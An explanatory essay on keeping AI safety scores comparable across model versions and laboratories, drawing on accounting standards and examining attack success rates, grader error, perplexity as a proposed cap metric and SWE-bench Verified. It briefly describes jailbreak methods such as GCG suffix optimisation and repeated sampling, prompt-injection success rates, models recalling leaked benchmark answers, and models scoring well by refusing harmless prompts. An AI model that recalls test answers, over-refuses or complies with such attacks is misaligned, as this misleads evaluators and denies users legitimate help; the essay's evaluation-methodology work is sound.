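# Keeping AI safety metrics comparable across model versions and across laboratories

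## What makes two safety scores comparable

AI developers publish safety scores with each new model, and readers compare these with the scores of earlier models and of rival developers' models. Such a comparison is informative only if the two scores measure the same thing in the same way, or if the reader knows how the measurements differ.

Suppose a laboratory reports that its previous model gave harmful answers to 4% of test prompts and its new model to only 2%. Between the two tests, the laboratory rewrote some of the prompts, used a different AI model to grade the answers, and turned on a setting that lets the tested model reason at length before it replies. It never ran the old model on the new test, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether the new model is safer. If the old model would have scored 4% on the new test, the new model is safer. If it would have scored 2%,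 the whole improvement came from the changes to the test. If it would have scored 1%, the new model is worse.

Something similar happened in 2026, in the opposite direction. In February Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.38% of a set of harmful requests. In May it reported 98.18% for the same model. The rate of harmful answers had nearly tripled, from 0.62% to 1.82%, although only the test had changed. The new version covered 16 policy areas instead of 15, and a newer Claude model did the grading. The old grader had tended to give scores at the extremes of the scale, so some moderate violations may have passed as harmless. The two figures alone are not enough to separate the grader's effect from that of the other changes. Anthropic warned that older models' scores might "differ slightly" from those in earlier reports, which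 fits the 1.2-point fall in harmless responses but understates the near tripling of harmful ones.

Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's new model in May, gave harmful answers to 2.02% of the requests. It looks more than three times as harmful as Sonnet 4.6 when compared with Sonnet's February figure, but only slightly more harmful when compared with Sonnet's May figure of 1.82%.

### Basic terms

These figures come from system cards, the documents developers publish with their models to report capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. They are also called model cards or model reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. System cards have no common format. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, partly because they saw little consistency in the details developers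 give.

Many of the scores in a system card come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 known flaws, since repaired, in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns up to 16 points for the steps it completes. Every reported number also has a metric definition, which specifies what the tester counts, out of what total, and who or what does the grading. Anthropic's "harmless response rate", for example, is the share of prompts for which the model's response did not facilitate the requested harm.

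To test a model on anything beyond simple questions, a tester needs a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives the model tools, passes it tasks and records its answers. Elicitation is the wider work of bringing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, reasoning effort, repeated attempts or extra training. Both affect scores. Anthropic ran ExploitBench in May with two versions of the harness, a plain one and one that added prompts when a model tried to stop early or neared the end of its budget. With the added prompts, Opus 4.8 scored 5.45 points instead of 5.02, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.17 instead of 3.37. The smaller gaps may be due to chance, since there were only three trials per version, but the results don't suggest that the prompts add a fixed amount that a reader could subtract.

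Test conditions can change which of two models scores as safer. In September Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests, both without a system prompt, as outside developers access it, and with the system prompt used on the consumer site claude.ai. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions given to the model. Without it, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33% of requests, compared with 3.66% for the earlier Opus 5. With it, Fable 5.1 had the lower rate, at 0.47% compared with 1.46% for Opus 5.

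### Two comparisons and the decisions that rest on them

Readers either follow one laboratory's models over time or compare several laboratories' models at one time. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, does both. It compares one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, though its purpose was to assess the reporting, not the models.

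When a laboratory compares its own models, it controls both measurements and can often rerun the old one. Nobody has that control in comparisons across laboratories, and some results are missing. In October Anthropic (2026) published a chart of how often attackers succeed with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in content such as a web page or an email. Three of the rival models on the chart, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, have no results for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 5.5 was most vulnerable on those tasks, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% in coding and 4.0% in tool use. An overall rate that leaves out the screen tasks could therefore make a model look considerably safer than it is.

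Decisions about how to release a model can depend on comparisons like these. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the biological safeguards it had used for Opus 5, rather than the broader ones it uses for Opus 5.5, because Sonnet 5.5's ability to help develop new weapons was estimated to be similar to or below that of Opus 5.

Comparisons between models also inform decisions about the thresholds in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out which capabilities call for which protections. One threshold in Anthropic's framework covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic conceded that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed this threshold. It treated Opus 5 as having crossed it, noting that Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models it had already treated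 that way. It judged Opus 5 to be below the higher threshold, for novel weapons, partly because it considered another model, Claude Mythos 5, stronger in that domain. Anthropic also ran direct tests, so it did not rely on comparisons alone. Still, an error in one of the comparisons would affect the threshold decision for Opus 5, and then the decision on any later model that Anthropic measures against Opus 5.

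Regulators have an interest too. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for risk assessment under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as a key component of the European code. They also argue that thorough documentation supports public trust by giving governments and outsiders the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. They cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning about the harm that selective evidence from companies can do.

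### The accounting definitions

Investors make the same two kinds of comparison, between one company's results in different years and between different companies' results. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which has set accounting standards for US companies since 1973, gives definitions for this purpose in Chapter 3 of its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), part of Concepts Statement No. 8.

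FASB defines comparability as the quality of information that lets users identify and understand how items are alike and how they differ. A comparison requires at least two items, so no safety score is comparable by itself. For example, Sonnet 4.6's 98.18% is comparable with Opus 4.8's May score but not with Sonnet 4.6's own score from February.

Consistency means using the same methods for the same items, either over time within an organisation or across organisations in a single period. FASB treats consistency as a means to comparability. In AI testing, it means using the same prompts, grader, harness and settings for both models. Anthropic did this in September with a test in which an automated attacker tries to get past a model's cyber safeguards. It removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, upgraded one of the graders, and then ran four models on the revised version. Those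 four results share a method, but the results Anthropic had published before used a different one.

FASB warns against confusing comparability with uniformity: "like things must look alike and different things must look different." Anthropic's old grader could fail this test even though it marked every model in the same way, because it could give a moderately harmful answer the same mark as a harmless one. A model that often gave moderately harmful answers could therefore have scored the same as one that never did.

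Scores are harder to compare when models have different reasoning settings. Developers can turn off reasoning in Opus 5, but users of Fable 5.1 cannot turn it off. Anthropic therefore reported Fable 5.1 with reasoning on and averaged Opus 5's results on the bare model over both settings. This applies the same rule to both models, which is to test each one as users can get it. Whether the two scores are comparable depends on the question. They are suitable for someone choosing between the products, but someone who wants to know whether training made the newer model safer would do better with Opus 5's score with reasoning on. Forcing Fable 5.1 to answer without reasoning would make the settings uniform, but it would measure a product that nobody can use.

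FASB adds that allowing several methods for the same thing reduces comparability, even when each method is sound. If two laboratories define a harmful answer differently, readers may be unable to rank the laboratories even though both definitions are defensible. Companies create the same problem when they report non-GAAP measures, which are financial figures they calculate by their own rules.

### Why comparability is not the first priority

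FASB ranks comparability below relevance and faithful representation. Information must be able to make a difference to a decision, and it must faithfully represent what it claims to represent. Comparability makes information more useful only if the information already meets both requirements.

The same reasoning applies well to AI tests. In one cybersecurity test with safeguards off, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 produced a full working attack on a part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. That result matters even without an earlier score to compare it with. Conversely, two scores from a grader that overlooks moderate violations may be comparable but still mislead the reader about both models.

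FASB seems right to rank comparability below relevance and reliability, because if a grader misses the behaviour in question, the difference between two of its scores will miss it too. The international accounting framework of 1989 treated all three qualities as equally important, and AI safety offers some support for that older view, since many safety metrics have no known safe level. For some of these metrics, comparability is most of the value. Anthropic notes, for example, that its scores for misleading behaviour are most useful for comparing models with each other, because the grading covers each behaviour even in sessions where it is unlikely to come up.

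Under this ranking, FASB accepts that a temporary loss of comparability, caused by applying a new standard only from its adoption onwards, may be worthwhile if the new method is more relevant or more faithful in the longer term. Disclosure can make up for part of the loss. By this reasoning, a laboratory should replace a grader that lets moderate violations through, even though the new scores will not match the old ones. It should also tell readers what changed and, where it can, score the older models again, both of which Anthropic did in May.

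FASB's example, however, is of a temporary reduction in comparability. A standing note in Anthropic's tables attributes shifts in older models' results to "routine evaluation updates", and the same model, Opus 4.8, went from 97.98% harmless in May to 97.46% in July. If every release brings another revision, the reduction becomes permanent, and a reader is safer comparing models within a single system card's tables than across cards.

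### The order of the checks

A reader comparing two safety scores has several things to check, and checking them in the right order saves work. If the scores count different things, there is little point in asking whether the gap between them could be due to chance.

1. **The metric definition.** Both scores should count the same outcome over the same total, with the same grader. The invented laboratory fails here, since it changed the grader.
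2. **The test and the model version.** The tasks should be the same, and each score should belong to the exact version of the model that the reader has in mind. The laboratory had rewritten some of its prompts.
3. **The testing conditions.** These include the harness, the system prompt, any active safeguards, the number of attempts and the reasoning setting, which the laboratory also changed.
4. **The size of the difference.** The gap should be larger than chance would produce, and large enough to change a reasonable reader's judgement, which is what accountants call materiality.

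When a check fails, the laboratory may still be able to make the scores comparable by running the old model again and revising the old score. Accountants call this restatement when it corrects an error. If the old model is no longer available, an anchor (a model or task that appears in both the old test and the new one) may link the two sets of scores. A laboratory that prefers its own version of a standard metric can publish a reconciliation, a table that shows each step between the two figures. Comparisons between laboratories come last because they need all of this from organisations that did not plan their tests together.

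The hypothetical laboratory can easily make its scores comparable if it still has the old model. It can run that model on the new prompts, with the new grader and reasoning turned on, and report the result next to the 2%.

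## Checking that the metric is defined the same way

One name can cover several safety metrics, and "attack success rate" is a common example. Researchers use it to report how often attackers get a model to do something prohibited, and they compare rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. In studies of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, the rate is usually the share of goals the attacker reached within the number of attempts the researchers allowed, although the name suggests the share of attempts that succeeded.

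In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked when attack success rates can support a comparison. They treat each published rate, which comes from one set of prompts and answers, as an estimate of a wider quantity that readers want to know, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker succeeds against the model. Two rates are comparable if those wider quantities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own quantity accurately. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, and a larger trial wouldn't fix the comparison. They found that published jailbreak comparisons often have the same mismatch between the quantities compared.

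### What counts as a failure, and out of what total

Suppose a user asks for help building a phishing website and the model supplies a page that doesn't work. One tester may count this as a safety failure because the model complied, while another may not because the attacker gained nothing usable. Most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, though researchers increasingly question this convention. Anthropic's harmless response rate is closer to the second tester's rule, since it depends on whether the response facilitated the harm.

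The choice of prompts is also part of the definition. For a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented this as a failure to enforce the policy. On prompts like these, a model may get the best score just by refusing harmless questions.

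The failure rate also depends on which prompts are counted in the total. For example, a laboratory might send 1,000 harmful prompts to a product in which a separate filter blocks 600 before they reach the model. The model answers the other 400, 20 of them harmfully. The failure rate for the product is 2% of all prompts, while the rate for the model is 5% of the prompts that reached it. A reader who compares one laboratory's 2% with another's 5% may therefore be looking at identical systems.

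### One attempt or many

The number of attempts can change a rate more than any other choice. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on one try therefore has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve tries, and about a 96% chance in thirty.

Laboratories have used different values of *K*. According to a July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Anthropic reported cybersecurity challenges as pass@30, which counts a task as solved if any of 30 tries succeeds, and OpenAI reported them as pass@12. On identical tasks, the model above that succeeds on 10% of tries would have scored 96% by Anthropic's rule and 72% by OpenAI's. OpenAI often reported tests of self-improvement on a single try, and multiple-choice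 questions on biological risk as consensus@32, where the model answers 32 times and its most common answer counts. Consensus voting raises the score on questions where the model's most common answer is right and lowers it on the rest.

An average rate is not enough to convert one kind of rate into another with the formula. The result also depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks or goals, as three invented models show.

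| Chance of success per try | One try | At least one of 12 | At least one of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every goal | 10% | 72% | 96% |
| 20% on half the goals, 0% on the rest | 10% | 47% | 50% |
| 100% on a tenth of the goals, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

So a 10% average success rate can become at most 72% over twelve independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect when they tested two of Meta's Llama 2 models on 100 harmful prompts. They varied temperature and other settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. The success rate on one try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

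They also re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The older attack, GCG, adds a string of characters to the prompt and refines it over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 31% for GCG and 89% for their own method, which varies the model's settings. For GCG, they graded one response per prompt. For their own method, they generated 392 responses per prompt, eight from each of 49 settings, and graded the one that a scoring model ranked as most harmful. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would still produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which method is better. A fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the strings from GCG's 500 steps on each prompt.

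Repeating a plain prompt many times can produce a success rate close to that of an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues reported that the smaller Llama 2 chat model complied with 31% of their prompts when asked once, without a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model up to 50 times per prompt at a high temperature, it complied at least once on 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but the result suggests that some elaborate attacks add less than their success rates imply.

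The appropriate number of attempts depends on the threat. A single attempt is a reasonable model of an ordinary user who asks once. The rate over repeated attempts is more relevant for someone who wants instructions for a weapon, because that person can ask the same question many times, provided the developer doesn't detect the attempts and close the account. A laboratory that records every attempt can report both rates, but if it keeps only the final rate, nobody can calculate the other one later.

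### Who or what does the grading

A grader may be a person, a set of rules or another AI model. A simple rule might count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "I can't help with that", which would miscount an answer that says this and then complies. An AI grader can judge the content, but it also makes errors, and these may differ from one tested model to the next.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a grader's errors affect the reported attack success rate. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes, then the reported rate is on average *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). In their example, attacks succeed against two models exactly half the time, and the grader is right on 80% of each model's answers. If *t* and *f* are 76% and 16% for the first model,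 and 90% and 30% for the second, the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Using the same grader for both models, even one with equal overall accuracy on both, is therefore not enough to make the scores comparable.

Graders sometimes make more errors on one model than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that both a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader often marked as harmful. The researchers rarely saw this error with other models.

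When a model rarely fails, even a good grader can distort the score. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the grader recognises 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the unsuccessful ones. The reported rate will be about 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged attacks will be false alarms. If the laboratory then adopts a new grader version with half as many false alarms, the rate falls to 1.4%, and an unchanged model looks about a quarter safer. Many published safety scores are in this range, including the harmful-answer rates near 2% that Anthropic reported in May 2026.

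A laboratory that knows the error rates can correct for this by subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing the result by *t* − *f*. This gives 50% for both models in the example above. To find *t* and *f*, people have to check a sample of each model's answers, using a clear rule for what counts as harmful. Mistakes in these checks make the correction less accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for every model tested, and say that jailbreak studies rarely do so.

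### Averages, worst cases and weights

Most headline scores combine results from several categories. Claude Haiku 5.5's prompt-injection rates are 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% on screen tasks. A laboratory that gave the three rates equal weight would report an average of 9.5%. One that ran 80% of its tests on coding and 10% on each of the others, then pooled the results, would report 3.0%, and one that reported only the worst category would report 24.4%.

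None of these is wrong. The pooled figure suits a customer who uses the model mainly for coding, while an attacker who can choose the target will choose the screen. The main reason for laboratories to publish category results is that readers can then apply the same weights to both models. Category results also show where a flawed category has affected the total. With 16 equal categories, like those of Chu and colleagues, one category of harmless prompts that a model answers 90% of the time adds 5.6 percentage points to its overall rate.

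Readers often can't do any of this because the definition is missing. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard form for test results that includes the metric used, and fills it in for three models from published information. The form for the open model OLMo 2 lists a metric for every capability score, such as the share of exactly matching answers, but the metric for its one safety score, 80.6, is blank. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the entire safety section is blank.

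### Perplexity as a yardstick across laboratories

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested that developers adopt perplexity as a common measure of model capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards, and had published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

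Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, measured in nats. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, the same as if it gave equal probability to twenty options.

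Averaging the loss per token makes perplexity hard to compare across models, because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 600 nats on a text of 1,000 characters, so they predict it equally well. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the text into 200 tokens, the average loss is 3 nats per token and the perplexity is 20.1. If the second model's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, the average is 2.4 nats and the perplexity is 11.0. The second model looks far better only because its tokens are shorter. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference. Since 600 nats are about 866 bits, each model's loss is about 0.87 bits per character.

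The same problem can arise within one laboratory's series. OpenAI reported log-perplexity, the average loss, for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of data from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with later models below 0.8. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the concern that the series may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o. The size of any error is unknown, but it could be large compared with the differences between models. If a new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91 and look worse than GPT-3.5.

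Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-4o's tokenizer can't by itself have caused this acceleration, because the model came out in 2024, two years earlier.

### Anthropic's reply

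Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve on 4 December. The two companies measure loss on different texts and in different units, so Kaplan cautioned that readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

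The main problem with using loss is that it describes a model after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable.

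Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show a similar pattern. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability at a given perplexity rises about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would, especially once a cap gave laboratories a reason to put more effort into the other stages of training.

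Kaplan also objected that a laboratory could evade the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, summarises the argument that a laboratory could, with almost no effort, change its training to make the loss figure worse without making the model weaker. Developers are tempted to inflate their scores on ordinary benchmarks, but under a cap they would want their models to look less capable than they are.

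The remaining objection concerns the limit's effect on research. If developers may not improve pretraining, they have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes, from Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could use the wait to find better ways to train.

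### What a fixed text and unit would repair

If all developers measured their models on the same text, in bits per character, and let each model see the same amount of preceding text, an outsider could compare the heights of the curves as well as their shapes, and could tell which laboratory's pretrained model predicts that text best.

The text would have to be fair to every laboratory. OpenAI's codebase would be a poor choice, because OpenAI's models may have trained on other code by the same engineers in the same style. The text would also have to stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it, or avoid training on anything like it to stay under a cap. A third party could hold the text, but would need access to pretrained models that laboratories don't normally release.

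Even on the same text, the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that this can happen because perplexity also depends on the models' confidence. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 60% in 90 cases out of 100, but only 0.1% in the other ten. A second model gives it 60% in 80 cases and 20% in the other twenty, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. The first model is right more often, but its perplexity is higher (3.2 versus 2.1). For frontier models, whose predictions are usually well calibrated after pretraining, this is probably a smaller problem than the missing reinforcement learning.

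No choice of text or unit would answer Kaplan's three objections or show how far a model surpasses people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Perplexity ranks models against each other, so someone would still have to decide which value corresponds to which degree of superiority over humans. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

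Kaplan would keep loss as a measure, alongside a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the laboratories would verify the results. This proposal answers the objection about reinforcement learning, but the capability scores in Kaplan's argument come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Anthropic would have to publish how that version differs from the public one before anyone could compare those scores with a rival's public-version score.

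## Checking which test and which model version were used

Two scores with the same metric definition may still come from different tasks or different versions of a model. Testers have good reasons to revise their tests, and developers often keep updating a model after launch without changing its name.

### Why tests change

Some tests become too easy. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost all of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, with 30 tries at each. Researchers call such a test saturated, because a better model could hardly score higher. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer track progress with its existing cyber benchmarks and made harder ones a priority. A new, harder test can't show a trend until someone runs the older models on it.

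Public test questions also circulate online with their solutions and end up in training data, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 had apparently done this on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model reduced one problem to adding 27,903 and 32,768, then gave the sum as 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 was the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic had tried to filter AIME material out of the training data, but rephrased questions and official solutions had got through.

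Other tests contain broken tasks. In τ²-bench, a model plays a customer service agent who has to follow company policy. Anthropic found several faults in the setup and grading of the airline section and wrote a corrected version. The corrections helped some models much more than others. Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1% and 70.0% on the original version, but 87.8% and 77.4% on the corrected one. Claude Opus 4.1 went from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to half a point ahead.

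Time limits also change, sometimes in tests of dangerous capabilities. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts with PhD-level training use a model to help write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count how many of 18 possible critical failures the protocol contains. Fewer failures mean the model's help was more dangerous.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
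|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The groups with more time made fewer errors, regardless of which model was newer. Anthropic acknowledged that the trial conditions may explain some of the differences, but also cited the trial as a sign that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The figures can't support that comparison, though they do support Anthropic's main conclusion that the models remained on the safe side of its threshold. Anthropic had tightened the threshold from 4.5 failures to 1.8, and all three models were above both values.

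### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding tasks, each based on a real bug report or request from an open-source Python project. The model changes the project's code, and the task counts as solved if the changed code passes a set of tests hidden from the model. OpenAI built the benchmark partly for safety work. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key component of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety framework.

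Laboratories have not all run the same tasks. OpenAI (2025) used a fixed subset of 477, because the other 23 would not run on its computers. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later releases, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 confirm the 500. Epoch AI runs 484.

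A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on all 500, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it solved. The real effect is probably much smaller, since the laboratories left tasks out for technical reasons and not because models failed them. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it excludes would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The missing tasks therefore matter mainly when two models are within a point or so of each other, as the leading models were in early 2026.

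The number of trials has also changed. Anthropic averaged Opus 4.5's score over five trials and Opus 4.6's over 25. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic went back to five, according to *Section 6*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card. Because Anthropic averages the trials, extra ones make the score steadier but don't raise it, whereas extra tries under pass@30 do.

Anthropic also changed the reasoning setting between the two models. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% with extended reasoning off, and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% with reasoning on at maximum effort. Turning reasoning on lowered Opus 4.5's score to 80.6%, and adding a prompt to use its tools more and write its own tests first raised Opus 4.6's score to 81.4%. Both changes were larger than the 0.1-point gap between the headline scores, so those scores don't show which model is better at programming.

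In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description didn't mention. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

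OpenAI also found that solutions had leaked. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software release that introduced an option the hidden tests required.

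Bad tests lower a capable model's score, while leaked solutions raise the score of a model that remembers them. Later results suggest that leaks came to matter more. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed about 30 of the 500 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 faulty ones, it solved more than 50 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. A very strong model might guess some of the unstated requirements, but memory is a more likely explanation for so many successes.

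The faults also affect a safety threshold. Anthropic uses the 45 tasks that should take an engineer more than an hour as a checkpoint for autonomy, and a model passes by solving more than half on average. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 tasks, short of the 22.5 required. If hidden tests wrongly rejected its solutions to two of the other tasks, it actually passed. The result had no important consequences, because Anthropic already met the security standard that the checkpoint calls for. Models have since far exceeded the threshold. Vals AI, which has now archived the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 90% of the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours and all three of the longer ones.

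### Models that change under the same name

A model's name may not identify one fixed system. *Version Drift*, an essay on the problem, describes how developers handle this. Google's "latest" names for its Gemini models switch to a new release when one becomes available. OpenAI offers dated snapshots, so customers can keep using one version. Anthropic has fixed identifiers and some older short names that point to dated releases. A tester who records only the short name may be unable to tell later which version produced the score.

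The essay cites a comparison by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found substantial differences between versions on tasks including mathematics, code and sensitive questions. They could not establish the cause from outside OpenAI. New training may have caused the differences, but a developer can also change a product's behaviour by editing its system prompt, filters or the tools it can use.

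Even a single system card may contain results from several versions of a model, because developers save and test snapshots during training. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training and several "helpful-only" ones without it. Most of the card's results come from the released model, but many of the results for dangerous capabilities come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Reporting the highest score is sensible for a safety assessment because it reduces the risk of missing a capability. But a later model's score is comparable only if Anthropic chose it in the same way, from a similar number of snapshots, since the highest score tends to rise by chance with more snapshots.

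OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale with o3-mini in January 2025. Its *o3-mini system card* says that the results of red-teaming (people trying to make the model misbehave) and of two persuasion tests came from a nearly final version. OpenAI judged that the risk recommendations based on those results were still valid for the released version.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

Both the test and the older models changed in OpenAI's reports on disallowed content, which includes sexual content involving minors and help with violent crime. OpenAI's models were scoring near the maximum on its original "Standard" tests, so it introduced harder ones called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built these around cases that its existing models handled badly, using conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. The score is the share of outputs that don't break the relevant policy.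 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results for the new model and three predecessors, and warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use.

The harder tests made differences visible again. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories. Two of the drops were statistically significant: from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore, and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. OpenAI tested the model without the product's other safeguards, and it applies an additional safeguard to graphic sexual content.

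The way OpenAI chose the prompts may affect the comparison. When testers select prompts because existing models failed on them, those models will look worse than a new model that is equally safe overall but fails on different prompts. OpenAI doesn't name the models it used to find the difficult cases, but if GPT-5.3 Instant was among them, the new model's real decline may be larger than the table shows.

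Category names do not reliably show whether a test has changed. OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" without altering the test, so a reader can still match it with the older category. It kept the name "hate" but merged the "harassment" test into that category, so the new "hate" scores are not comparable with the old ones.

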